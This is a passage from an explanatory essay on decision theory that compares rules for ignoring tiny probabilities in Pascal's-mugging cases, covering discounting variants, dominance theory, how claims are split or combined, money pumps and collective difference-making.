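*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes combining outcomes into bins until each bin reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and an agent can swap one sure unit of value for a prospect with two prizes, ten million units and one unit, each with a probability of one in 1.5 million. Neither prize reaches the threshold alone, but together they make a 1.33 in a million chance of five million units on average, worth about 6.7 units, so the agent accepts. The huge prize counts only because it shares a bin with a trivial one. To prevent this, the essay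 combines only outcomes of similar value, for example those within a factor of ten of each other. The agent then rejects this prospect but would accept it if the prizes were nine and ten million units. The essay acknowledges that this rule fails for a prospect with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times the one before, because no two of them can share a bin.

A more ordinary difficulty is that similarity doesn't sort outcomes into fixed groups. A prize of 8 units is within a factor of ten of both 1 and 60, but those two are not within a factor of ten of each other. Whether the agent counts the 60 can therefore depend on whether it groups the 8 with the 1 or with the 60.

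### Five versions of the rule

Kosonen examines five more precise versions, and one pair of lotteries separates most of them. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100:

| Number drawn | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A pays | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Lottery B pays | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays at least as much as A whatever the number is, and more if it is 50, so a sensible rule should rank B above A. The threshold is 3 per cent, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple.

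| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $6.00 | $6.90 | B |
| Naive discounting | $5.05 | $5.00 | A |
| Lexical discounting | $5.05 | $5.00 | A |
| State discounting, A compared with B | $5.00 | $5.00 | B, after a tie |
| State discounting, each compared with receiving nothing | $5.05 | $5.00 | A |
| Stochastic discounting | $5.10 | $5.10 | B, after a tie |
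| Tail discounting | $5.11 | $5.11 | B, after a tie |

*Naive discounting* drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100 per cent. It drops the $100 prize in both lotteries, which leaves A with 50 chances in 99 of winning $10 and B with 49 in 98. The rule ranks A above B because number 50 wins $10 in A but $100 in B, where the rule ignores it.

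*Lexical discounting* does the same but uses ordinary expected value to break ties. The tie-break corrects one fault of the naive rule, which is indifferent between nothing and a tiny chance of a million dollars. It doesn't help here because A and B are not tied.

*State discounting* ignores unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. To compare A with B, the agent treats all the numbers that give the same pair of payments as one state. Numbers 50 and 51 are then separate states, and the agent ignores both. A and B pay the same in the remaining states, so the tie-break favours B.

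The agent reaches this answer only because both lotteries use the same draw. Suppose instead that A depends on a coin that pays $10 on heads, nothing on tails and $100 if it lands on its edge, with chances of 50, 49 and 1 per cent. B depends on a second coin with the same payoffs but chances of 49, 49 and 2 per cent. Each lottery has the same chances of each prize as before, but now the agent ignores every state in which either coin lands on its edge. In the remaining states A has an expected value of $5.05 and B $5.00, so the agent prefers A. But B stochastically dominates A, since it has the same chance of paying at least $10 and twice the chance of paying $100.

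State discounting can also lead an agent in a circle. With a threshold of 2 per cent, take three more lotteries on a number from 1 to 100:

| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P pays | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Q pays | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| R pays | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares P with Q, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2 per cent, which is high enough to count, so P is worth $20 and beats Q. When it compares Q with R, number 1 is a separate state and the agent ignores it, so Q beats R by $10 to $1. When it compares R with P, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and the agent ignores both, so R beats P by $1 to nothing. The agent therefore prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P.

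The agent could avoid going in a circle by dividing up the states with all three lotteries in view. It then ignores numbers 1 and 2 and chooses Q. But if someone withdraws R, which the agent was not going to choose, the agent switches from Q to P. The agent could instead compare each lottery separately with receiving nothing, but that gives the wrong answer about A and B, as the table shows. It could also discard dominated options before applying any of these rules. Kosonen thinks this may look ad hoc, and the agent would still go in a circle, because none of P, Q and R dominates another.

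*Stochastic discounting* adds up value in steps. The agent multiplies the first $10 by the chance of winning at least $10, then the next $90 by the chance of winning at least $100, and stops when the chance falls below the threshold. Both lotteries have a 51 per cent chance of at least $10 and less than a 3 per cent chance of $100, so the agent in effect treats the $100 prize as a $10 prize. Both lotteries are then worth $5.10, and the tie-break favours B. Pruss's rule trims only half the threshold from each end, so it would treat A's $100 prize as a $10 prize but count B's in full.

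*Tail discounting*, the tail rule, orders the outcomes from worst to best, removes 3 per cent of probability from each end and scales up the rest. It removes 3 points of A's 49 per cent chance of nothing from the bottom, and the 1 per cent chance of $100 and 2 points of the chance of $10 from the top. This leaves a 48 in 94 chance of $10, and B ends up with the same. The rule always removes the same total probability, so how finely the outcomes are divided makes no difference.

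These last two rules never prefer a dominated prospect, but they violate the independence axiom, which implies that replacing part of a prospect with something worse can't make the whole better. Suppose C pays $1 with a probability of 98 per cent and otherwise nothing, while D pays $1 with a probability of 99 per cent and otherwise loses the player a million dollars. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the tail rule ignores the loss, whatever its size, and prefers D, valuing it at $1 and C at $0.99. But D is C with its 2 per cent chance of nothing replaced by a 2 per cent chance of an even bet between winning $1 and losing a million. The agent would refuse that bet if it were offered alone. A defender can say that the rule is meant to ignore unlikely losses, but that doesn't explain why an agent should refuse a bet and also want it as part of a larger prospect. The next section considers how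 somebody could exploit this over a series of choices.

### Totals or changes

An agent with a tail rule or a stochastic rule must also decide whether to apply it to final states or to changes from its current state. Kosonen compares a sure $1 with a gamble that has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise wins $10, using a threshold of 2 per cent. Someone with no money who uses stochastic discounting ignores the loss and takes the gamble. Someone with $2,000 who applies the same rule to final wealth is sure of ending up with at least $1,000, so the rule counts the loss in full and favours the sure $1. If they both apply the rule to changes in wealth instead, it favours the gamble for both.

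This choice determines whether the charity agent pays. Suppose its threshold is one in a million, and it thinks there is a two in a million chance that some unrelated disaster will kill 10¹⁵ people whatever the agent does. Refusing the stranger raises the chance of 10¹⁵ deaths by 10⁻¹⁰. A tail rule applied to totals ignores the worst outcomes of each option, up to a total probability of one in a million. That leaves a one in a million chance of 10¹⁵ deaths if the agent pays and a slightly higher chance if it refuses. The rule therefore counts the full difference between the options, which is 100,000 expected deaths, and the agent pays.

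The agent also has to pay whenever uncertainty about the rest of the world is wide enough for paying to dominate keeping the money, as it was with an interquartile range of 10¹¹ lives. This is because the tail rule applied to totals never chooses a dominated option, even though the agent's threshold is 10,000 times higher than its credence in the threat. If the rule is applied to changes instead, the agent can keep the money, but only by choosing a dominated option.

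### Reckless verdicts or circular preferences

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that this kind of difficulty affects every precise version of the threshold view. Some lotteries, like Pruss's, consist entirely of unlikely outcomes that nobody should ignore, so a defender of thresholds needs a way to tell those cases from the others. According to Cibinel, any such procedure either gives verdicts as fanatical as those of expected value or produces circular preferences. The argument also applies to the tail rule and to thresholds that vary with the context.

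An agent must choose between two grants. The first has a two in a million chance of saving 10¹⁵ people and will also save one person for certain. The second has a 10⁻¹⁰ higher chance of saving the 10¹⁵ people but doesn't save the one person. Both chances are above a threshold of one in a million, so both count. If the agent values each grant separately, as the tail rule does, the second is better by almost 100,000 expected lives. The agent then lets one person die for an extra chance of one in ten billion, which is what the threshold was meant to prevent.

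To avoid this, the agent could compare the grants directly and ignore any difference in probability below the threshold. It then prefers the first grant. But suppose it is offered a series of grants, each of which saves one more person for certain than the last and has a 10⁻¹⁰ lower chance of saving 10¹⁵ people. The agent prefers each grant to the one before. After 20,000 steps, it has a grant that saves 20,000 people for certain and has no chance of saving 10¹⁵. But the chance of saving 10¹⁵ people is two in a million lower than with the original grant. That difference is above the threshold, so the agent prefers the original.

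Cibinel concludes that unless someone finds a general framework for thresholds, we must either accept fanaticism despite its drawbacks or question whether normative decision theory is viable. Tarsney's theory provides a third option because it doesn't rank every pair of options. When the background is narrow enough, it permits either grant at each step. Stochastic dominance is never cyclic, so the theory's requirements aren't either. Its drawback, as before, is that it doesn't require the agent to save the one person.

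### One person's risk and everyone's

A threshold can also apply to the risk to one person or to the risk that anybody is harmed. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that neither works. A threshold for each person's risk can ignore practically certain deaths when many people are exposed, as the cancer rules can. Lundgren and Stefánsson infer that any acceptable threshold must depend on how many people are at risk, and then ask how many people a decision-maker should consider at once.

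Suppose a one in two million chance of death counts as negligible when no more than 1,000 people face it. A new chemical exposes ten million people to that chance, in 10,000 towns of 1,000. Each town may ignore the risk, although the probability that somebody dies in at least one of the towns is more than 99 per cent. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no acceptable rule can ignore a practically certain death, so the decision has to cover the whole population. But the regulator must then consider everyone the chemical will ever affect, and all the other chemicals introduced later. Nobody can do that, and even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an agent that couldn't predict the future.

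Defenders of thresholds might reply that any theory is hard to apply to all of the future, but expected value has the advantage that its results add up. If each of the 10,000 towns counts its own 1/2,000 of an expected death, the total is five, and no town needs to know about the others. With a threshold, a town's answer may be wrong unless it knows what the others face. The objection is therefore strongest against thresholds that regulators use to save effort. It has less force in the charity agent's case, where the 10⁻¹⁰ is already the chance that anyone dies as a result of the threat.

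### Risks that would need explaining

Martin Smith agrees that some risks can be ignored, but he identifies them by how abnormal they are instead of how improbable. Most people would drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache without considering that they might kill someone on the way. Nobody should get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one marked ticket means death, however many blank tickets there are, even if the drive is more likely to kill. A fatal crash would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes or a driver who fainted, but drawing the marked ticket would not, because every ticket was equally likely to be drawn.

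In his theory, each outcome gets a grade for how much explanation it would need, given the agent's evidence. Normal outcomes have grade 0. The agent may ignore outcomes above some grade and calculate expected value from the rest, using their ordinary probabilities. A group of outcomes has the lowest grade of any outcome in it, because explaining why "blue or brown asbestos" came out of the wall takes no more explanation than the easier of the two. So if an outcome counts, at least one of its parts still counts however it is divided. Dividing outcomes can still change a result when some parts are normal and others are not, but he proves that beyond a certain level of detail, dividing them further makes no difference.

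This approach handles Pruss's lottery well, because no number drawn would need explaining, so every number counts. It also lets the charity agent ignore the stranger, because a great deal would need explaining if an unsupported message about 10¹⁵ lives were true. But it doesn't let an agent ignore small chances in honest lotteries. If a random draw decided whether the devil's tickets worked, no result would need explaining, and an agent that values extra years equally would have to accept all 50,000 trades. The approach also keeps the very unlikely payoffs in the St Petersburg game, so it won't help someone who finds thresholds attractive because of that game.

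Smith raises another problem himself. Twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, and if any one fails the roof will fall. Each failure would be abnormal, so by his rule a collapse is no less abnormal, and someone thinking of moving in may ignore it. But if each support has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the roof has an 18 per cent chance of collapsing. Requiring an ignorable risk to be improbable as well as abnormal doesn't help, because we can divide the collapse into detailed versions that are each improbable. Smith leaves the problem open. It is serious because many real disasters have many possible causes, each of which would be surprising.

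Critics have also objected that the theory lets people choose dominated options and ignore severe or easily treated conditions. In a later paper, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith suggests breaking ties by expected value, so that an agent never chooses an option that is worse in some state and better in none. Unlike lexical discounting, this works for lotteries A and B, because the agent ignores the same states for both. But if a coin landing on its edge is abnormal enough to ignore, the agent still prefers the dominated lottery in the case of the two coins, as it did under state discounting.

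Smith replies that whether a medical risk is abnormal depends on the evidence. A traveller with no symptoms may ignore the possibility of having Lyme disease, but might have to consider it after finding a tick bite. He accepts that an agent may ignore even the worst possibilities. If the road to one shop passes some embassies, a shopper doesn't have to consider the chance of hitting an envoy's car and so causing a nuclear war. But the shopper may consider it, because Smith allows an agent to follow ordinary expected value instead. His theory therefore permits the charity agent to refuse but doesn't require it to.

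### The chance of disaster and the chance of making a difference

An agent that has settled how to group outcomes might still compare the wrong probability with its threshold. Some people dismiss work on preventing an AI catastrophe as a Pascal's mugging, and others answer that it can't be one because the probability of catastrophe is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this answer uses the wrong probability. In one example, God will flip a fair coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but the offer is still a mugging because the chance that handing over your wallet makes any difference is minute.

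On Thornley's view, a person's chance of averting a catastrophe is large enough that work on AI safety isn't a mugging, partly because only a few acquaintances separate almost anyone from the leaders of governments and AI companies. But we can infer little from the number of links about how much influence survives each one, so it is weak evidence for any particular probability. The probability also depends on who is choosing, since a government may have a good chance of preventing something that a single donor almost certainly can't. And if the work could make a catastrophe more likely, the agent has to subtract that chance.

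The distinction can change what the agent does. Suppose the stranger tells the charity agent about a disaster that the agent already thinks has a 50 per cent chance of killing 10¹⁵ people, and offers to prevent it. The agent's credence in the offer is 10⁻¹⁰. The naive rule and the tail rule both apply the threshold to the probability of the disaster, which is far above any threshold whether the agent pays or not. They therefore count the difference between the two options in full, and the agent pays. State discounting ignores the offer, because it applies the threshold to the probability of the states in which paying changes the result. Kosonen notes that this version naturally captures the idea of ignoring very small changes in probability. But it is also the version under which the agent's choices among P, Q and R formed a cycle.

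Tarsney's threshold applies to differences too, but to differences in the chance of reaching each level of value. All the outcomes that reach a level count together, so listing blue and brown asbestos separately makes no difference. In Pruss's lottery, playing gives a far better chance of reaching every level above zero and only a slightly worse chance of avoiding a loss. If the player's other wealth follows a Laplace distribution, an interquartile range of only ten cents is enough to make refusing irrational. If the player knew their other wealth exactly, the theory would permit refusing, because only refusing rules out losing a dollar.

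The 50 per cent disaster changes little on this theory. If the agent's uncertainty about everything else has an interquartile range of 10⁹ lives and is independent of the disaster, the approximate threshold for giving up one sure life falls from 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the sure life now helps to reach any ordinary total only in the half of cases without the disaster. The agent's credence of 10⁻¹⁰ is still below the threshold, so it may keep the money. If the range is 10¹¹ lives, it still has to pay.

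## Splitting one claim into many, and many claims into one

Even with a good way of grouping outcomes, an agent can group only the claims and choices it receives, and other people often decide how to divide those. An engineer can describe one danger as a thousand scenarios, and a stranger can split one large demand into a hundred small ones. Expected value gives the same total either way, but the answers from threshold rules and the dominance theory sometimes depend on the division, and the two fail in different circumstances.

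### One danger described as a thousand

Suppose that a chemical plant has a one in 10,000 chance of an explosion that would kill a million people, which is 100 expected deaths. The engineers who inspect it send the agent a careful report. Instead of one entry for "explosion", the report lists 1,000 sequences of leaks, sparks and failed alarms, of which at most one can happen. Each has a probability of 10⁻⁷, and together they make up the whole danger:

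1,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁴

An agent with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ that considers each entry separately finds every one ten times too unlikely to count, so it drops all 1,000 and treats the plant as safe. If the engineers had sorted the sequences into 50 types, each type would have had a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the agent would have counted the full 100 deaths.

This can happen even when everyone is honest. Engineers list separate sequences because that shows them what to repair, so the more thorough their analysis, the safer the plant looks to this agent. A dishonest owner can get the same result by adding irrelevant detail, such as the day of the week a leak starts. Fifty types of explosion split across seven days make 350 entries, each with a probability of about three in ten million.

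The agent can avoid the mistake by adding up the scenarios before it applies the threshold, as the tail rule does automatically. But the remedy may also be split into many small purchases. Suppose each sequence needs its own safety valve, and the money for each valve would otherwise save a hundredth of a life. Buying all 1,000 valves would save 100 lives in expectation, while spending the money elsewhere would save ten. If the agent applies the tail rule to changes, each valve has only a 10⁻⁷ chance of making a difference, so it buys none. If it applies the rule to totals, it buys 990 and stops when the remaining chance of an explosion is one in a million. That is a sensible place to stop, but applying the rule to totals also made the charity agent pay the stranger when an unrelated disaster was already likely enough to count.

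### Minutes and centuries

A risk over time can be split into periods of any length. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging* points out that a one in 100 chance of an existential catastrophe per century is the same as a chance of about one in 5 billion per minute. An agent whose threshold lies between those figures would ignore the risk if it is measured per minute, but not if it is measured per century.

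An agent that ignores chances below one in a million will ignore this catastrophe over any period shorter than about three and a half days. Suppose the agent can buy complete protection by the day or by the week. The chance of catastrophe on any one day is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so an agent that decides every morning never buys protection. The chance in a week is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, so an agent that decides every Monday always buys it, if the price is reasonable. Over a century, the first agent follows its rule every day and still runs the full one in 100 risk.

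A lower threshold makes this less likely. With Monton's threshold, the agent would ignore the catastrophe only if each decision covered less than about a sixth of a millisecond. But that threshold is too low to stop the stranger.

Thresholds for moral risk have the same problem. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney considers people who accept an absolute duty, such as keeping promises, but are unsure whether it applies. Suppose someone has tickets to a game but thinks they may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. In the simplest cases, stochastic dominance forbids going to the game once the chance of a binding promise reaches one half. If the chance is 30 per cent, the person may go. If there is also an independent 30 per cent chance that they promised to help somebody else that evening, they may skip helping that person too, although the chance of breaking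 at least one promise is now 51 per cent. Tarsney offers a reply but concedes that it is "intuitively imperfect".

### Many stories that urge the same act

The opposite problem arises when many unlikely claims all support one action. Suppose the stranger sends the charity agent 1,000 messages. Each contains a different story about how an enormous number of people will die, and in every story the same single payment will prevent the deaths. The agent gives each story a credence of 10⁻⁷, which is below its threshold of 10⁻⁶.

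The probability that matters is the chance that at least one story is true. It can't be lower than the chance of any one story, 10⁻⁷, or higher than the sum of them all, 10⁻⁴. Where it falls between those limits depends on how the stories are related:

| How the stories are related | Chance that at least one is true | Agent with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| All are true or all are false | 10⁻⁷ | Ignores them |
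| The sender is genuine with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, and each story then has a separate one in five chance | About 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Ignores them |
| The sender is genuine with probability 10⁻⁵, and each story then has a separate one in 100 chance | About 10⁻⁵ | Counts them |
| The stories are independent | Just under 10⁻⁴ | Counts them |
| At most one can be true | 10⁻⁴ | Counts them |

Claims from one source are usually correlated, because they all depend on the source being honest and well informed. Apart from lucky guesses, the chance that at least one of a sender's stories is true can't exceed the chance that the sender is honest and well informed. An agent should therefore estimate that chance first and use it to cap the total probability it gives the stories. If it instead gave each new message a credence of 10⁻⁷ and added them up, the eleventh message would take the total over a threshold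 of 10⁻⁶, and the sender can write more messages with almost no effort. A long run of different stories is also evidence that the sender is making them up.

Kosonen similarly argues that even if a googolplex of people each paid the same mugger for a thousand quadrillion happy days, the chance that any of them would be rewarded would still be tiny, because every reward depends on whether the mugger has magical powers.

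The engineers' report also came from one source, but adding up its entries was right because they are improbable for a different reason. Each sequence of leaks and sparks has a probability of 10⁻⁷ because the parts rarely fail, and if one sequence doesn't happen, the others are no less likely. Each of the stranger's stories has a probability of 10⁻⁷ mostly because of doubt about the stranger, which applies to every story at once. Some cases are harder to classify. Messages signed with 1,000 names may have one author, and engineers at different firms may all rely on the same faulty database. An agent that wrongly treats related claims as independent can overestimate the danger by up to a factor of 1,000. If it wrongly treats independent claims as related, it ignores a real danger of one in 10,000.

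If each story threatens different people, an agent maximizing expected value doesn't need to know whether the stories are connected. With 10¹⁵ people in each story, the expected deaths total 10¹¹ either way. If the stories are connected, so that all are true or all are false, there is a very small chance of losing everybody, while independent stories carry a larger chance of losing one group. This difference matters under the dominance theory. Suppose the interquartile range of the background is 10⁹ lives and the payment would otherwise save 1,000 people, so the threshold is 10⁻⁶. The agent may then refuse if the stories are connected, but must pay if they are independent.

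### A hundred small payments

Under the dominance theory, a stranger can also gain by splitting one demand into several smaller ones. Tarsney's approximate threshold for giving up s lives is s divided by the interquartile range, so a smaller demand has a lower threshold. The following calculation extends that formula to repeated demands and is not one of the published theorems. It assumes an interquartile range of 10⁹ lives and a credence of 10⁻¹⁰ in the threat.

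| Demand | Chance of disaster that paying removes | Approximate threshold | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life's worth of money | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | May refuse |
| A hundredth of that | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ | Must pay |
| A hundredth of that, for a hundredth of the protection | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹¹ | May refuse |

The stranger can exploit the second row by renewing the threat. Suppose he demands a hundredth of a life's worth today, then returns tomorrow and says the same people will die unless he gets another hundredth. Giving in removes the full 10⁻¹⁰ chance of those deaths, but only for that day. An agent that considers each demand alone must give in every time, so after 100 days it has given up a whole life's worth, which it could have refused to give up at the start.

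An agent that foresees the later demands is better protected. If it expects to meet all 100, it must first choose between giving up one life in total and accepting the 10⁻¹⁰ chance now, and it may refuse. But with fewer than about ten demands left, the total it would still give up is small enough that it must continue. The stranger therefore does best to hide how many times he will return. The agent can defend itself by including the losses from later demands that giving in is likely to invite when it decides whether to meet today's demand.

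The trick doesn't work when the chance shrinks in proportion to the payment, as in the third row. If both are divided by n, the condition for having to pay becomes p/n > (s/n)/IQR, which simplifies to p > s/IQR. Most honest projects are more like this. A tenth of a research grant usually buys roughly a tenth of the progress, so dividing the grant doesn't change what the theory requires. The trick also doesn't matter when 100 unrelated strangers each make a separate, independent threat. Paying them all would sacrifice one life and remove a total chance of about 10⁻⁸, so the theory would require the agent to pay even if they asked for the whole sum at once.

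Threshold rules have the opposite weakness. An agent that ignores probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁰ will refuse the stranger even a penny. But when a real danger and its remedy are both divided into small parts, as with the safety valves, the agent may ignore every part and do nothing.

### Paying to keep what one already has

The last section described a bet that an agent following the tail rule would refuse on its own but want as part of a larger prospect. Kosonen shows how someone could make money from such inconsistencies by making offers in the right order.

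Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson illustrates it with an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the pay difference is large. The dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he likes better. After three swaps he has his original contract and is $60 poorer. Gustafsson requires the victim to know all the offers in advance, because losing money to somebody who knows more isn't necessarily irrational.

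The money pump against threshold rules works because they violate the independence axiom. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* describes independence as the contested one of the four standard axioms of expected utility theory. It is also the axiom that requires the weight of a chance to be proportional to its probability, and threshold rules break that requirement.

Here is a version with numbers. The agent's threshold is one in a million. It has an arrangement with a rescue team for a rare emergency that has two chances in a million of happening. If it happens, the team will certainly save a million people. The arrangement is worth two expected lives, and the agent counts them because two in a million is above its threshold. A broker then makes two offers, and the agent knows about both from the start:

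1. Before anyone knows whether the emergency will happen, the broker offers to make the arrangement permanent, for a fee that would otherwise save a tenth of a life.
2. If the agent declines and the emergency happens, the broker will offer a different team, which has a 40 per cent chance of saving ten million people and otherwise saves nobody.

The agent reasons backwards from the second offer. If the emergency happened, it would accept the new team, because 40 per cent is far above the threshold and four million expected lives are better than one million. Declining the first offer therefore means having a 0.8 in a million chance of saving ten million people, which the agent counts as zero. Paying the fee secures a two in a million chance of saving a million people, worth 1.9 lives after the fee, so the agent pays. But if it had declined both offers, it would have kept the original arrangement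 without paying the fee.

An expected value maximiser would refuse to pay the fee and would welcome the second offer, which raises the arrangement's expected value from two lives to eight. The threshold agent pays to avoid that offer. All five versions of the threshold rule from the last section violate independence in a case like this.

A defender might say that the agent never had the free arrangement, because it knew that it would swap teams later, so the fee was worth paying. Kosonen accepts this but replies that only the agent's own preferences put the free arrangement out of reach, and those preferences are the argument's target. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the same reply in defence of money pumps in general. The reply is persuasive if one thinks that a rational agent's preferences should work together over time. Someone who judges each choice by the options open at that moment can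 resist it.

### Ways out of the pump

The simplest escape is *myopic choice*, which means treating each offer as if it were the last. A myopic agent declines to give up the fee, because it already has the arrangement it prefers, and then takes the second team if the emergency happens. But the broker can reverse the order and start the agent with the second team. The agent counts that arrangement as worthless, so it gives up a tenth of a life to switch to the first team. If the emergency happens, it prefers the second team again and switches back, ending up with what it had at the start, minus the fee.

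Kosonen gives another case against myopic choice, called Discounter's Ruin, with a threshold just below 1 per cent:

- The first gamble has a 1 per cent chance of winning $10 and otherwise loses one cent.
- Anyone who wins can swap the $10 for a 1 per cent chance of $10,000, and otherwise loses $10.
- Anyone who wins again can swap the $10,000 for a 1 per cent chance of $10 million, and otherwise loses $10,000.

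Each chance is just above the threshold and each swap looks favourable, so a myopic agent accepts all three. Together they give a one in a million chance of winning, which the agent would have ignored if offered it in a single step. With more stages, the broker could make the overall chance as small as he liked. Splitting a tiny chance into stages can therefore lead an agent to act on it, just as splitting a danger into scenarios can lead an agent to ignore it.

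*Resolute choice* means making a plan and keeping to it. A resolute agent declines both the fee and the second team, even though it would prefer that team when the time comes. This works, and keeping a guaranteed rescue of a million people doesn't seem unreasonable. Resolute choice runs into trouble when the unlikely outcome is a disaster.

In a concrete version of Kosonen's example, a machine cures one person's headache. A warning light has a two in a million chance of coming on. If it does, there is a 49 per cent chance that the machine will kill ten billion people and a 51 per cent chance that it will cure the headache as usual. A stop button shuts the machine down safely without curing the headache. Any sensible agent would press the button if the light came on, and an agent with a threshold of one in a million would too, because 49 per cent is far above the threshold.

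Before the machine starts, however, that agent prefers not to have the button. Without it, the chance of disaster is 0.98 in a million, which the agent treats as zero, so the machine cures the headache in every case the agent takes seriously. The button adds a two in a million chance that the headache goes uncured, which the agent does count. It would therefore pay a very small sum to have the button removed. A resolute agent would avoid paying by resolving never to press the button, but when the light came on, it would then accept a 49 per cent chance of killing ten billion people to cure a headache.

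This is a stronger objection than the loss of a small fee, because it doesn't assume that being exploited is a sign of irrationality. An agent that isn't resolute still wants to remove the button. The example also shows why such an agent may avoid free information, since the warning light couldn't disrupt its plans if the agent could never see it.

*Self-regulation*, a rule the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed for cyclic preferences, forbids any choice that could lead, through the agent's own later preferences, to something the agent would reject if it could choose among all the final results at once. In the rescue-team case, the natural version of the rule applies to whole plans. It gives no guidance there because the agent would reject both plans in a direct choice. Declining the fee leads to the second team, and accepting it means paying for an arrangement that was available for free.

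The agent could use a narrower rule and avoid only plans that cost more than an otherwise identical plan. It would then refuse to pay the fee and end up with the second team. But it values this arrangement at nothing, and it valued the one it refused to pay for at 1.9 lives. Kosonen thinks it is arbitrary to forbid wasting a little money while allowing the agent to choose a plan it considers much worse. The broker can also get around the rule by making the permanent arrangement very slightly more likely to succeed than the free one. The plans are then no longer identical, so the agent pays the full fee for almost no improvement.

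Agents are also vulnerable to a money pump at the threshold itself. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million and has a 0.999999 in a million chance of saving 10¹² people. Somebody offers to raise it to exactly one in a million. The expected gain is one life, but the agent's valuation jumps from zero to a million lives, so it would sacrifice nearly a million people for the improvement. Kosonen finds this less worrying than the other pump because the agent at least gets something in return. Gradually reducing the weight of chances near the threshold would also reduce how much the agent would sacrifice.

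Other theories aren't completely immune. Agents who put no limit on value can face money pumps that involve gambles with infinitely many outcomes, because a reckless agent would give up whatever prize it won from some of these gambles to play again. Tarsney's dominance theory never requires the kind of loss described here, but it can permit one. With a background range of 10⁹ lives, the charity agent may pay the stranger one life's worth of money. If the stranger then offers nine-tenths of it back to cancel the protection, the agent may accept, leaving it with less than if it had refused to pay. It can avoid this by comparing whole plans, because refusing at the start dominates paying and then cancelling.

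### Judging a series of choices together

Nicholas Smith shares Monton's view that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. If the total probability of some outcome over the series is above the threshold, the agent shouldn't ignore that outcome in any single choice. This works well for the safety valves, which together remove a one in 10,000 danger, and for the daily decisions about protection, which together cover a century. It doesn't help with the rescue teams or the stop button, because each involves a single rare event.

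The reasoning can also support a conclusion that defenders of thresholds would reject. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when we consider the longer series to which each decision belongs, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. To the extent that the series should guide each single choice, we should maximise expected value in that choice too.

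The arithmetic for thresholds supports the same conclusion. Suppose a person makes 21 million decisions in a lifetime and applies a threshold of one in a million to the whole series. If each decision had an equal, independent chance of success, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision would be enough to reach the threshold. The stranger's 10⁻¹⁰ is well above that. Even 10,000 independent demands at 10⁻¹⁰ each would reach it, and the charity agent would then give up 10,000 lives for a one in a million chance of preventing anything. The length of the series matters most for a program that answers very many requests.

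The agent can refuse all 10,000 of the stranger's demands if they rely on the same supposed powers, because the chance that any of them is genuine then stays close to 10⁻¹⁰. Judging choices together is therefore safe only for an agent that can tell whether they depend on the same uncertain fact. The agent also needs a way to decide which choices are relevantly similar, and someone who wants it to ignore a danger will try to make each choice look unique.

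### Other people's choices

Even an agent that treats its own life as a single series may contribute to a disaster if everybody else reasons the same way. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system can fire at a small cost but has only a tiny chance of hitting. Suppose there are ten million systems, each with a one in two million chance of hitting. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 per cent. But if each operator ignores chances below one in a million, nobody fires.

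This version is a problem for rules that ignore unlikely states, because the state in which one operator makes the difference is so improbable. A variation is a problem for rules that ignore unlikely outcomes. In it, there are many asteroids, each very unlikely to hit, and each defence system can aim at only one. Every operator ignores its own asteroid, although at least one of them is almost certain to hit.

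Voting raises the same issue on a smaller scale. A common argument for voting is that a single vote has a tiny chance of deciding an election but would affect millions of people if it did. Someone who ignores tiny chances can't use that argument. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* similarly criticizes people who dismiss work on AI risk because one person is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, even if many people together could have a serious effect.

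Kosonen argues that to avoid such results, a defender of thresholds must accept *collective difference-making*, the principle that each agent should consider whether the whole group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. This could mean setting the threshold low enough that these conflicts don't arise, or treating everyone's choices as a series made by one person and ignoring a chance only if the total is below the threshold.

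The principle separates two cases in which a single payment has the same small probability of making a difference. On estimates Kosonen uses, a $10,000 donation to AI safety lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by about one in ten billion, which is also the charity agent's credence in the stranger. But $1 billion from many donors lowers it by about one in 100,000, above a threshold of one in a million. Any number of payments to the stranger would leave the total probability near one in ten billion. The comparison assumes that the donations don't all depend on one improbable fact, as the donations to positronium research did.

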